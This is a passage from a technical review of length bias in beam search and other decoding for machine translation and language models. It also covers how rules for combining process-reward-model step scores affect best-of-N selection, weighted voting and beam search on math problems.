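| Word reward, γ = 0.2 | −2.80 | −1.21 | −0.15 | −1.61 | Full |
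| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −2.40 | 1.99 | 6.25 | 6.79 | Padded |
| Bounded reward, γ = 0.6, *L* = 16 | −2.40 | 1.99 | 6.25 | 3.79 | Full |

Length normalization became the most common correction because it needs no tuning, but it does not estimate the right length. It scores a short and a long translation equally if their average token is equally probable. With a word reward, adding a token raises the score whenever the token's probability is above e^−γ. This threshold is 0.82 at γ = 0.2 and 0.55 at γ = 0.6, which is low enough for padding to raise the score.

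Murray and Chiang tune γ with a rule borrowed from the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. The decoder translates about a thousand sentences that have human translations, and the rule compares the lengths:

γ ← γ + η × (reference length − output length)

γ goes up if the output is too short and down if it is too long. Tuning started at γ = 0.2 with a step size η of 0.2 and stopped once the change was below 0.03. The rule does not measure translation quality. It relies on the assumptions that the right length is, on average, the length a human translator would write, and that one bonus per token suits every sentence.

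On the Russian–English system, both normalization and the tuned reward removed nearly all of the loss from wide beams.

| Correction | BLEU, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 1000 | Length, beam 10 | Length, beam 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Length normalization | 26.2 | 25.3 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Tuned word reward | 26.5 | 25.7 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

This is good evidence for Murray and Chiang's claim that the beam problem and the brevity problem are mostly the same. Brevity doesn't fully explain the beam problem, since a beam of 1000 still scored almost a point lower than a beam of 10 after correction. Neither correction was better overall. The word reward gave higher BLEU on Russian–English, normalization gave higher BLEU on German–English and French–English, and they tied on English–French. There, the uncorrected output was already long enough, and both corrections lowered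 the best BLEU from 26.1 to 25.5, though METEOR rose slightly.

The reward γ is easy to set wrongly. Varying it between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 4.5 points on Russian–English and more than 5 on German–English. The best value also differs between systems, even those with the same architecture and training data. With a beam of 10, tuning gave 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, so adding a token raised a translation's score if the token's probability was above 0.30 in the first system and above 0.70 in the second. The tuned value also changed with beam width within a system, so changing the beam means tuning again. Tuning took Murray and Chiang between seven minutes and almost 18 hours.

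### Predicting the right length

A fixed reward per token is the same for a sentence that needs eight words as for one that needs thirty. The bounded reward has a limit, *L*, that depends on the source sentence. The original version calculates *L* by multiplying the source length by the average number of target words per source word, which assumes that every sentence expands or shrinks by the same ratio. Yang and colleagues replaced the fixed ratio with a small network that predicts a ratio for each sentence from the system's internal representation of the source.

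They also devised two scores that don't use γ. The *bounded adaptive reward* adds, at each position up to the predicted length, the average negative log-probability of the tokens then in the beam. A token of typical probability therefore leaves the score unchanged, while a more probable one raises it and a less probable one lowers it. *BP-Norm* adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the length-normalized score, with the predicted length in place of the reference length. In the example above, if the predicted length is 16, the penalty takes 1 point off the short translation and 15 off the empty one. It takes nothing off the padded one, because BP-Norm penalizes only outputs that are too short and relies on the average to deal with long ones.

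Yang and colleagues compared the methods on Chinese–English news with beams of about 40.

| Method | What sets the length | BLEU | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (beam of 5) | Nothing | 32.88 | 0.87 |
| Length normalization | Nothing | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Google's exponent, α = 0.3 | Strength tuned on sample translations | 34.41 | 0.88 |
| Bounded word reward | Fixed ratio to the source | 35.98 | 0.98 |
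| Bounded word reward | Predicted ratio | 36.13 | 0.97 |
| Bounded adaptive reward | Predicted ratio | 36.23 | 0.98 |
| BP-Norm | Predicted ratio | 36.22 | 0.99 |

Google's system also penalized leaving source words untranslated, and Yang and colleagues included that penalty. Most of the improvement comes from having any target length. Predicting the length for each sentence added only 0.15 points to the bounded reward, and the three methods that use a prediction scored too similarly to rank.

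Length normalization left these translations at 0.88 of the reference length, but it brought Murray and Chiang's German–English output to 1.00 and Stahlberg and Byrne's English–German output to 1.03. Its effect can vary between systems because it doesn't aim for a particular length. Stahlberg and Byrne's uncorrected beam search, with a beam of 10, already produced translations of the right length, and normalization lowered its BLEU from 37.0 to 36.3. Exact search with length normalization scored 36.4. Its translations were no longer short, but they scored slightly lower than those of the plain beam, which suggests to Stahlberg and Byrne that normalization hides a fault in the model without repairing it.

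### When to stop searching

Part of the reason for normalization's poor results on Chinese–English was that the search stopped too early. One popular translation toolkit ends the search as soon as the best candidate in the beam is finished. This is correct for plain sums, because an unfinished candidate's total can only get worse, but an average can improve. For example, a candidate with ten tokens and a total of −3.2 averages −0.32. If its next six tokens are nearly certain and lower the total by only 0.1, it will finish at −0.21 and score higher than a finished candidate at −0.30. Stopping after a set number of finished candidates, another common practice, has the same problem.

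Yang and colleagues derive a bound for this case. If the longest output allowed has *R* tokens, a candidate with total *s* can't finish with an average above *s* ÷ *R*, because *s* can't rise. The search can stop safely once the best finished average reaches this bound. With this rule, length normalization's BLEU rose from 34.26 to 35.14 and its length from 0.88 to 0.91. For the adaptive reward, the search can stop when it has passed the predicted length and the best unfinished candidate scores below the best finished one, because candidates can gain no more reward after that length.

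Decoders for large language models still use approximate versions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) presents a method for making a model's output more factual. The method divides the final score by a length term with a tunable exponent, and it stops searching when the best finished candidate has a higher normalized score than the current score of every unfinished one. This saves computation, but it could cut off the ten-token candidate above.

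### Is the model at fault, or the search for its most probable output?

Researchers disagree about what causes the bias, but the corrections work whatever the cause. Stahlberg and Byrne take the empty translations as proof that the models fail to capture whether a translation covers its source. Murray and Chiang blame the token-by-token probabilities. If they are right, the problem should get worse with less training data, since a poorly trained model misjudges these probabilities more often. Their test only partly supports this. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered BLEU by 2.4 points with all the Russian–English data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth.

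Shi and colleagues ask why training doesn't remove the problem, given that their training data contained no empty translations. They found two causes. One is *label smoothing*, a common technique that prevents overconfidence by training the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability. In their German–English system without smoothing, tokens in correct translations had an average log-probability of −0.40. A twenty-word translation therefore scored about −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the average was −0.51 and the total about −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41. Smoothing lowers the score of each token only slightly, but the reductions add up over the length of the translation. Even so, smoothing only raised the share of empty outputs from 43.0% to 52.5% (with a beam of 512), so most of the empty outputs had another cause.

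The larger cause was the end marker. Every training sentence ends with the same marker, so the model learns that it is common and gives it some probability at every position. Shi and colleagues gave each target length its own end marker, which reduced empty outputs in German–English from 52.5% to 2.5%. Output length rose from 0.26 to only 0.74 of the reference length, so the change did more to fix empty translations than to fix the bias toward short ones.

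Training choices can greatly change the rate of empty translations with little effect on ordinary output. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) used exact search on English–German models and found that the empty translation scored highest for 64.7% of sentences with the standard model, 34.9% without label smoothing, and 0.9% when the training data included translations generated by another model. BLEU with ordinary decoding stayed between 26.8 and 28.1. The rate of empty translations fell slowly as models grew larger and was still 44.7% for the widest one.

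Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, think that most of this criticism is misdirected. They don't accept label bias as an explanation, because it arises when a model must choose outputs before it has seen all the input, and a standard translation system reads the whole source first. More importantly, they argue that we can learn little about a model from its most probable translation. They sampled translations from models for six language directions, drawing each token according to its probability. The samples were roughly as long as human translations, while beam search output from the same models was usually shorter.

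In their view, the models spread probability over so many translations that the top one is close to arbitrary. On sentences like those in training, 1,000 samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala on unfamiliar text, they covered less than 1%. When the empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples at all, it appeared about once. It can be the most probable single output even though the model rarely produces it.

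Eikema and Aziz recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead. The system draws a set of samples, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation resembles nothing else in the set, so it isn't chosen, even without a length correction. With 30 samples, this method scored higher than beam search on unfamiliar text for the language pairs with little training data (an average METEOR of 26.0 against 24.3) but lower on German and English (34.4 against 37.1). These results make it a real alternative to beam search, but they hardly show that searching for probable translations is a mistake.

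Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model's most probable output can be useless. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs, such as an empty line. A model that learns these frequencies exactly will rank a good translation first as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if the task is to write a scientific abstract, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possibilities, a bad output ranks first if more than about 8 in 10³⁰ examples are bad. This happens without any model error, because the probability of a good output is split among far more possibilities than the probability of a bad one.

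Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each exact length up to 12 tokens, in translation and in story writing. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were almost always fluent and relevant, which fits the finding that the scores work well within one length. They conclude that searching for probable output is fine if one first rules out degenerate outputs. But the wrong length is only one kind of degeneracy. A model that occasionally copies its input produces copies of about the right length, so no length correction will remove them. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar problem, in which wider beams produce more output in the wrong language and BLEU falls.

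### Tasks with one right answer

Adding up log-probabilities is not enough by itself to cause the bias. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) found that the bias doesn't appear in morphological inflection, the task of producing a particular form of a word, such as the genitive plural *Brüder* from the German *Bruder*. The models write the word one character at a time, with the same kind of network and the same summed scores as in translation.

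In tests on 90 languages, the empty string was never the best-scoring output of a Transformer, the type of network behind most current translation systems. Accuracy was 90.3% with a beam of 1 and 90.4% with exact search. With a neural hidden Markov model, the empty string scored best for 2.0% of words, nearly all in languages with little training data. In Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, it scored best 81% of the time.

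The difference arises because each character lowers the total log-probability so little that stopping early has almost no advantage. The Transformer's best output had an average log-probability of −0.62, or a probability of about 0.54, while the empty string averaged −6.56. Forster and colleagues suggest this may be because inflection nearly always has one correct answer, so the probability isn't spread across many outputs, or because the models had enough data for such a small task. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

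Inflected words are also short, which by itself limits how far a total score can fall. Grammatical error correction helps separate length from ambiguity, because its outputs are full sentences with few acceptable versions. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares it with translation and finds that wide beams hurt only translation, so ambiguity seems to matter more than length alone. Shi and colleagues' data also support this. When they removed training pairs with unusual target lengths, leaving the model less uncertain about how long a translation should be, empty outputs in English–German fell from 42.5% to 20.0%, and to 1.0% after a stricter cut.

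The two sides of the argument disagree less than they seem to. Ambiguity gives any single good translation a low probability, and how the model learned to use the end marker determines whether the empty translation has an even lower one.

### Length bias in large language models

General-purpose language models have the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, with 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer. When Alpaca's or Guanaco's was empty, the instruction was generally open-ended. This is the same pattern as in translation and inflection.

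Users rarely see this, because few systems search for the most probable response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says that sampling is now more common for open-ended text and that a beam width of 2 to 5 is enough for beam search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarization, but not for dialogue or stories.

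Narrow beams are still worthwhile in translation. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a version of Llama 2 trained to translate German reached a BLEU of 41.6 with a beam of 5, against 39.2 with cautious sampling. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested beams of 1 to 7 and found that, with an older type of translation model, about half of 124 target languages gained from a beam of 7. The study didn't test wider beams because of the earlier results on them. Much of the field has likewise dealt with the beam problem by keeping the beam too small for it to show.

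Machine translation models still produce translations that are too short, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to decoding. *Bridging Scientific Heritage* (2026) trained three models to translate between Arabic and Russian. Their output averaged between 5.9 and 6.9 tokens, compared with 9.0 for the reference translations. Qwen-7B, the only large language model of the three, had the shortest average output. The experiment didn't vary the decoding, so the training data could equally be the cause.

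A recommendation system built on a language model writes out the name of a product, choosing only tokens that lead to an item in the catalog. *LBR* (2026) points out that these tokens carry very different amounts of information, whereas the usual length corrections count them all alike. Once only one item in the catalog fits what the model has written so far, the remaining tokens are certain, so they add to the length but not to the sum. For example, a name with three tokens and a total of −3 averages −1.0, and adding three certain tokens would raise the average to −0.5. Dividing by length therefore favors long names, just as easy steps raise the average of a padded response.

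*Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that learned judges of translation quality also have a length bias, even though they don't add up log-probabilities. Making the judges larger doesn't remove the bias, which the study traces to the distribution of lengths and error ratings in the training data. Training a judge to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying its prediction by the length, reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments.

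Wide beams can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes beam search on reasoning problems with a noisy scorer. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the scorer has overrated the winner. The paper derives a maximum useful width, which grows exponentially with the square of the quality gap between right and wrong paths divided by the scorer's noise. When the language model's own probabilities served as the scores, that width was 1, so beam search gave no improvement at any width. A drop in accuracy with a wider beam is therefore not enough to diagnose length bias. Murray and Chiang could attribute their losses to length bias because they also measured output length and found that correcting it nearly eliminated the losses.

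## Choosing among finished responses

Murray and Chiang could attribute short translations to the scoring formula because they changed the formula and kept the model the same. Best-of-N selection allows the same experiment with step scores. Researchers can save the finished responses with their step scores and apply each rule for combining the scores to the same set, so any change in the selected response must come from the rule.

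Zheng built *StrictPRMBench* around this idea. Each pool contains 32 responses that QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, wrote for one problem from GSM8K or from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems. Seven scorers rated the steps. Five are PRMs, and the other two are InternLM2 reward models that normally rate a whole response. Zheng adapted these two by having them rate each response again after every step.

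### Deleting one step from a response

The main test measures how easily a missing step changes the selection. For each problem, Zheng took the response that a default rule ranked first (the minimum for the PRMs, the last step for the two adapted models) and deleted one necessary step, such as a calculation used in a later line, without changing the final answer. Zheng then replaced another response in the pool with the shortened copy, had the scorer rate the copy from scratch, and applied each rule again. The table shows how often the selection changed.

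| Scorer | GSM8K, product | GSM8K, geometric mean | MATH-500, product | MATH-500, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6% | 5.8% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.6% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2% | 3.9% | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

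The selection changed more often under the product in all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). Eleven of the 14 differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The exceptions are the two Qwen results and the RLHFlow result on GSM8K. The differences range from 0.7 to 26.7 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular scorer. The gap appeared at all five difficulty levels of MATH with no steady trend, so difficulty doesn't explain the range.

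Adding the copy to the pool could change the selection simply by pushing out the previous winner, so Zheng repeated the analysis without the cases where this happened, leaving 4,459 of 4,622. Among those, the average difference was 9.9 points, and whenever the selection changed, the new winner was the response with the missing step.

When a step is missing, a scorer can offset the resulting rise in the product by lowering its scores for the remaining steps, and these scorers did so to some extent. Zheng compared deletions of needed steps with deletions of dispensable ones, such as restatements. In all 14 combinations, deleting a needed step raised the product less often than deleting a dispensable one, with gaps of 9 to 41 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of deletion nearly always came from different problems, but it suggests that cutting restatements raises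 the product more reliably than cutting real reasoning does.

The minimum and the last-step rule were also steadier than the product, by 10.1 and 12.7 points on average. That doesn't make them better; the last-step rule, for example, is steady partly because it ignores every other step.

Human readers compared 200 pairs in which the product and the geometric mean had selected different responses after a deletion. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 pairs, had no preference in 84 and preferred the product's choice in one, with no majority in the other two. The readers may simply have preferred the longer text, since a deletion makes one response shorter.

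### The same accuracy from different text

Without any deletions, the product and the geometric mean were almost equally accurate with the Qwen scorer, even though they selected different responses for 216 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Both responses were right for most of those problems, and both were wrong for 54. For the remaining 13, the product selected the right response eight times and the geometric mean five times.

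Only 13 problems therefore affect an accuracy test, while a training set made from the winners would differ on all 216. Checking the final answers before training removes only some of this difference. Selecting by the product would leave 372 responses with correct final answers, and for 149 of them (40%) the geometric mean would have chosen a different response that also passes the check. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 107 of 447 (24%).

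Zheng didn't measure the length of the selected responses, but the formulas show which rule selects the shorter one. Each step scored below 1 adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its score. The product selects the response with the lowest total penalty, and the geometric mean selects the one with the lowest penalty per step. If they disagree, the product's choice has a lower total but a higher penalty per step, so it must have fewer steps. Ties aside, this was the case on all 216 problems. How many fewer steps it had matters a great deal for training, but that can't be determined from the formulas.

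Most of these differences are hard to see in a single pair. When readers compared responses that the product and another rule had selected from ordinary pools, they had no majority preference in 374 of 420 pairs. With the Qwen scorer, they had none in 137 of 140. This suggests that the choice of rule usually has little effect on the quality of any one response. But a consistent difference in length could still affect training by adding up over thousands of examples, even if no single example looks worse.

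The evidence is limited to responses from one model on two mathematics benchmarks, and Zheng makes no claim about how a trained policy would change. The near tie in accuracy doesn't prove that the rules are equally accurate, because the MATH-500 data are compatible with a two-point advantage for the product. A pilot with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer was inconclusive, with 13 changed selections under the product and eight under the geometric mean on 143 problems. Zheng also withdrew several results from an earlier version, including an analysis of pools of eight and a review by three experts whose completed forms turned out to be identical files. The public records lack the scores of the edited responses from the main test, so other researchers would have to rescore those responses to run the test on a new rule.

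### Why studies disagree about the best rule

Most other comparisons measure only how many right answers a rule selects. Lightman, Snell, Zhang, Wang and their colleagues do not report the length of the responses each rule selected, and they reach different conclusions about accuracy.

Lightman and colleagues found almost no difference between the product and the minimum of the step scores when selecting from 1,860 responses per problem. The product solved 78.2% of problems and the minimum 77.6% when neutral steps counted as positive, compared with 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted as negative. The best and worst of these results differ by only four of the 500 test problems. Snell and colleagues found that the last step's score clearly beat both the product and the minimum.

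Zhang and colleagues trace such disagreements to the difference between correctness scores, which suit taking the product or minimum across steps, and value scores, which suit using the last step's score.

When step scores measure correctness, the choice between the product, the minimum and the last score matters only because real scorers make mistakes. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, so that a right answer is still possible from there. (The hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* estimate this from a few completions.) Once a right answer is no longer possible, every later step is incorrect too. A perfect scorer's scores for a finished response are therefore all 1, or they drop to 0 at some step and stay there. The product, the minimum and the last score are then all 1 for a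 right response and 0 for a wrong one.

Perfect value scores, by contrast, can start low even in a right response. On a hard problem, they might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 as the answer comes into reach. The last value gives the response a score of 1.0, while the minimum gives 0.3 and the product 0.135. The low early values reflect how uncertain success was at the time, so they are no reason to reject a response that went on to succeed.

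Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by using 11 scorers to select the best of eight responses on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for six of the scorers when the responses came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Completions | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral version | Completions | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
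| RLHFlow, DeepSeek version | Completions | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen, trained on Math-Shepherd data | Completions | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, trained on Lightman's data | Humans | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Completions and an AI judge, where they agree | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen scorers trained on other groups' data, because they started from the same model. The one trained on labels from completions did best using the last step's score, and the one trained on human labels did best using the minimum, as the explanation predicts. The other completion-trained scorers fit the explanation less well. On these averages, the last step came first for only one of the four completion-trained scorers, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is significantly better for such scorers. With responses from a 72-billion-parameter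 policy, it came first for none of the four.

Much of the last-step rule's shortfall comes from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM. With the Mistral version of RLHFlow and the larger policy, the rule scored 67.1% there, compared with 83.4% for the product. Perhaps the scorer has little to evaluate when the final line only names an option. On the other six benchmarks, the last step has the highest average in five of the eight combinations of completion-trained scorer and policy, compared with one of eight when MMLU STEM is included, though in two of the five its lead is under a tenth of a point. The explanation by score type is probably right for ordinary mathematics problems, but it can't be relied on for every task.

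Some scorers also reduce the difference between rules. With four of the publicly available scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. In those responses, the minimum rule and the last-step rule give the same result, so the scorers were in effect scoring the final answer, even under a rule meant to take earlier steps into account.

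A rule judged by accuracy also gets no credit for rejecting bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer responses by hand and found that a substantial share contained reasoning errors, and that the share rose with problem difficulty. In a best-of-N test, rejecting such a response can't raise the rule's accuracy, and lowers it if the response selected instead is wrong.

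### Noisy labels and high scores

How developers turn completions into labels also matters. Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 study of completion-trained scorers, point out that an imperfect model often fails to finish a solution that was going well, so the fraction of successful completions (the soft label) underestimates good steps. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, while a high score means that the model usually succeeded from that step. For this reason, they prefer rules that emphasize high scores.

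Hard labels err in the other direction because one lucky completion is enough to mark a bad step as correct. This makes high scores less trustworthy and low scores more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues trained scorers on both kinds of label and compared the maximum with the minimum on GSM8K, using three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma with extra math training | Mistral with extra math training |
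|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft labels, minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard labels, maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard labels, minimum | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

For all three models, the maximum was better with soft labels and the minimum with hard labels. The gaps, from 1.1 to 3.5 points, are larger than most in the comparisons above. This is good evidence that the best rule depends on the labels, because the problems and the underlying models stayed the same.

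Differences in the labels also help reconcile the earlier results. Lightman and colleagues used human labels, and *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels and the minimum step score. Snell and colleagues used soft labels from 16 completions per step, and they suggest that these labels explain why the last step's score worked best. The studies also used different policies and scorers, so the labels may not be the only reason.

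The first steps of a response have the noisiest scores, since it is hard to predict the outcome from an opening line. Wang and colleagues found that including a few more steps from the end usually improved selection, but going back to the beginning often made it worse. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, summing the logits of every step gave an accuracy of 54.2%, and summing only the last three gave 57.8%. A scorer trained only on whole solutions reached 56.8%, which is better than summing every step but worse than summing the last three. Limiting the sum to three steps also stops it from growing with the length of the response, which may explain some of the gain.

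Averaging step scores shrinks the differences between good and bad reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked models by their average step scores, and the lowest-ranked model scored only about 23% below the top one (6.58 against 8.50). Under a stricter measure, the lowest score was about 52% below the highest. The paper attributes the smaller gap to averages giving credit for each valid step even when the argument as a whole fails. If the same happens among responses to one problem, a few easy extra steps could change which one is chosen.

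Zhang and colleagues had a large language model judge each step as right or wrong, then chose the response with the highest average, meaning the highest share of right steps. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge and the smaller policy, accuracy was 65.3%. It rose to 67.6% when the same judge instead compared whole responses two at a time in a knockout tournament. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and the larger policy, however, averaging did better, reaching 69.0% against the tournament's 67.7%.

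### Voting on the answer

Weighted voting makes the final answer depend less on the aggregation rule, because one response with an inflated score is weighed against the combined scores of all the responses that share another answer.

Suppose five of eight responses reach the right answer in ten steps each, and three reach a wrong answer in three steps each. A lenient scorer gives every step 0.95. The product of the step scores is then 0.60 for each right response and 0.86 for each wrong one, so best-of-N selection picks a wrong response. In a vote weighted by these products, the right answer wins by 2.99 to 2.57. It also wins if the weights are sums, means or minimums. But products still give longer responses less weight. If the right responses had 16 steps each, their total would be only 2.20, and the wrong answer would win.

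Sun and colleagues used the same kind of scorer for best-of-N selection and weighted voting, but took the minimum of the step scores for the first and their product for the second. A rule that works well for choosing the best response may not be the best rule for weighting votes.

Best-of-N selection ignores how many responses agree, which is useful information. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with the smaller policy, a majority vote among the eight responses averaged 66.2% without any scorer. Nine of the 11 scorers did worse under all three rules. For a developer who only needs the answer, combining votes with the scores may well matter more than choosing between the product and the minimum.

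The vote selects an answer, but several responses usually share it, so a developer who needs training data still has to choose one of them. When Snell and colleagues worked with chains of revised responses, they first found the winning answer in each chain by weighted voting and then took the highest-scoring response that gave it. The scorer they used for these chains rated whole responses. With a PRM, the choice of response would depend on the aggregation rule, as it does in best-of-N selection.

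The scoring method in *PRISM* (2026) separates these two decisions within a single score. A verifier marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and accepts or rejects the final answer. A response scores at most 0.3 if its answer is rejected and at least 0.5 if it is accepted, and the share of correct steps determines the exact score within each range. Padding therefore can't lift a response with a rejected answer above one with an accepted answer. It can still lift one accepted response above another, because adding a correct step raises the share whenever some other step is neutral or incorrect. If the winners become training examples, those comparisons between accepted responses determine which text the policy imitates.

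## Searching over unfinished responses with beams and trees

Best-of-N selection compares responses that have all reached an answer. Beam search and tree search also have to rank unfinished responses, and the ones they drop are never completed, so their outcomes stay unknown. It is difficult to compare partial responses that have covered different amounts of the solution, or to compare finished responses with unfinished ones.

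In step-by-step beam search, each round adds one step to every unfinished candidate, so all of them have the same number of steps, and the sum and the mean rank them in the same order. But one candidate can be further along than another after the same number of steps. In the pencil problem, response A opens with "4 × 12 = 48", which scores 0.90, and response B opens by restating that each box holds 12 pencils, which scores 0.98. A search that keeps only one candidate will keep B, whether it uses the sum, the mean, the product or the latest step's score.

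The product chose A by 0.81 to 0.78 in best-of-N selection, but it can favor B in beam search. B's extra steps lower its product, but B hasn't written them yet in the first round. If the beam is wide enough to keep both, A finishes after two steps with 0.81, while B has 0.88 at that point and falls behind only when it writes its fourth step. The product can therefore reward padding until the later steps are scored. An accurate value score would avoid this mistake, since restating a fact hardly changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

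### One round of beam search

Suppose a beam keeps three candidates. After two rounds it holds a finished response F and two unfinished ones, X and Y. The policy writes two possible third steps for each unfinished response. Including F, that makes five candidates, so the search has to drop two.

| Candidate | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (finished) | 0.80, 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.90 |
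| X1 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.800 | 0.486 | 0.60 |
| X2 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.767 | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| Y1 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 | 2.28 | 0.760 | 0.422 | 0.88 |
| Y2 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.700 | 0.336 | 0.70 |
| Dropped | | F, Y2 | Y1, Y2 | X2, Y2 | X1, X2 |

The sum drops the finished response only because it has one step fewer. The mean keeps it and drops every continuation of Y. The latest-step rule instead drops every continuation of X. This is reasonable for value scores but makes little sense for correctness scores, because the rule drops X for a doubtful third step but keeps Y despite an equally doubtful first step.

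The rules also differ in when the search can safely stop, meaning that no unfinished candidate could still overtake the best finished one.

- **Product:** It can only fall, so the search can stop at once. F leads with 0.720 and nothing can catch up.
- **Sum:** It can rise by up to 1 with every step. If responses may have 40 steps, X1 could still reach 39.40, so the search has to run to the limit.
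- **Mean:** It can rise too. Two more steps at 0.98 would lift X1 to 0.872, above F.
- **Latest step:** The next score could be anything up to 1, so a lead proves nothing.

A program can keep F from being pruned by setting finished responses aside and pruning only the unfinished ones. The search still has to rank F against the longer candidates at the end. With latest-step scores, developers also have to choose a stopping rule, such as the 40-round limit used by Snell and colleagues.

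### Search that made easy problems harder

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model as the policy and budgets of up to 256 responses per problem. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but with large ones its advantage shrank and it often did worse than best-of-N.

Averaging over all problems hides opposite trends on easy and hard ones. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels according to how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Their explanation is that the PRM's scores on easy problems are already mostly correct, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant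 features that the PRM rewards. On harder problems, the policy rarely finds the right answer unaided, and the benefits of guidance outweigh its drawbacks.

The responses support this explanation. One problem is to work out how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two exchange rates. The search found a response whose first six steps score 0.21, 0.32, 0.31, 0.60, 0.87 and 0.92. The sixth step gives the correct answer, 40, but the response continues with "And we're done!" (0.91), a line announcing the final answer (0.90), and more lines like these. In another example, the response restates the solution of a one-line equation several times, and every restatement scores above 0.90.

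Under the latest-step rule, the first two lines of filler lower the score of the "daps" response only from 0.92 to 0.90, a difference that noise in the scorer could easily reverse. With the same two lines, the sum would rise from 3.23 to 5.04 and the mean from 0.54 to 0.63, while the product would fall by 18%. The mean rises so much because the early scores are low, so anything written after the answer scores well above average.

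Snell and colleagues also found the opposite failure, solutions of only one or two steps. Low early scores may explain this too. The search will discard a careful first step that scores 0.21 in favor of any response that jumps to an answer and scores higher. In one geometry example, five consecutive steps of a correct solution scored between 0.01 and 0.03, so the search kept the solution only because the other responses scored no higher. The solution's closing line, "That's correct," raised its score from 0.36 to 0.39. Snell and colleagues present these as individual cases and don't say how common either failure was.

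Snell and colleagues chose the final answer by weighted voting, but voting can't bring back a response that the search dropped in an earlier round. They also tested *lookahead search*, in which the policy writes up to three more steps before the PRM scores a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but with equal compute it generally did worse than the other methods, partly because the extra steps use up compute. They also see it as the strongest optimizer of the three and therefore the one that exploits the PRM's errors most.

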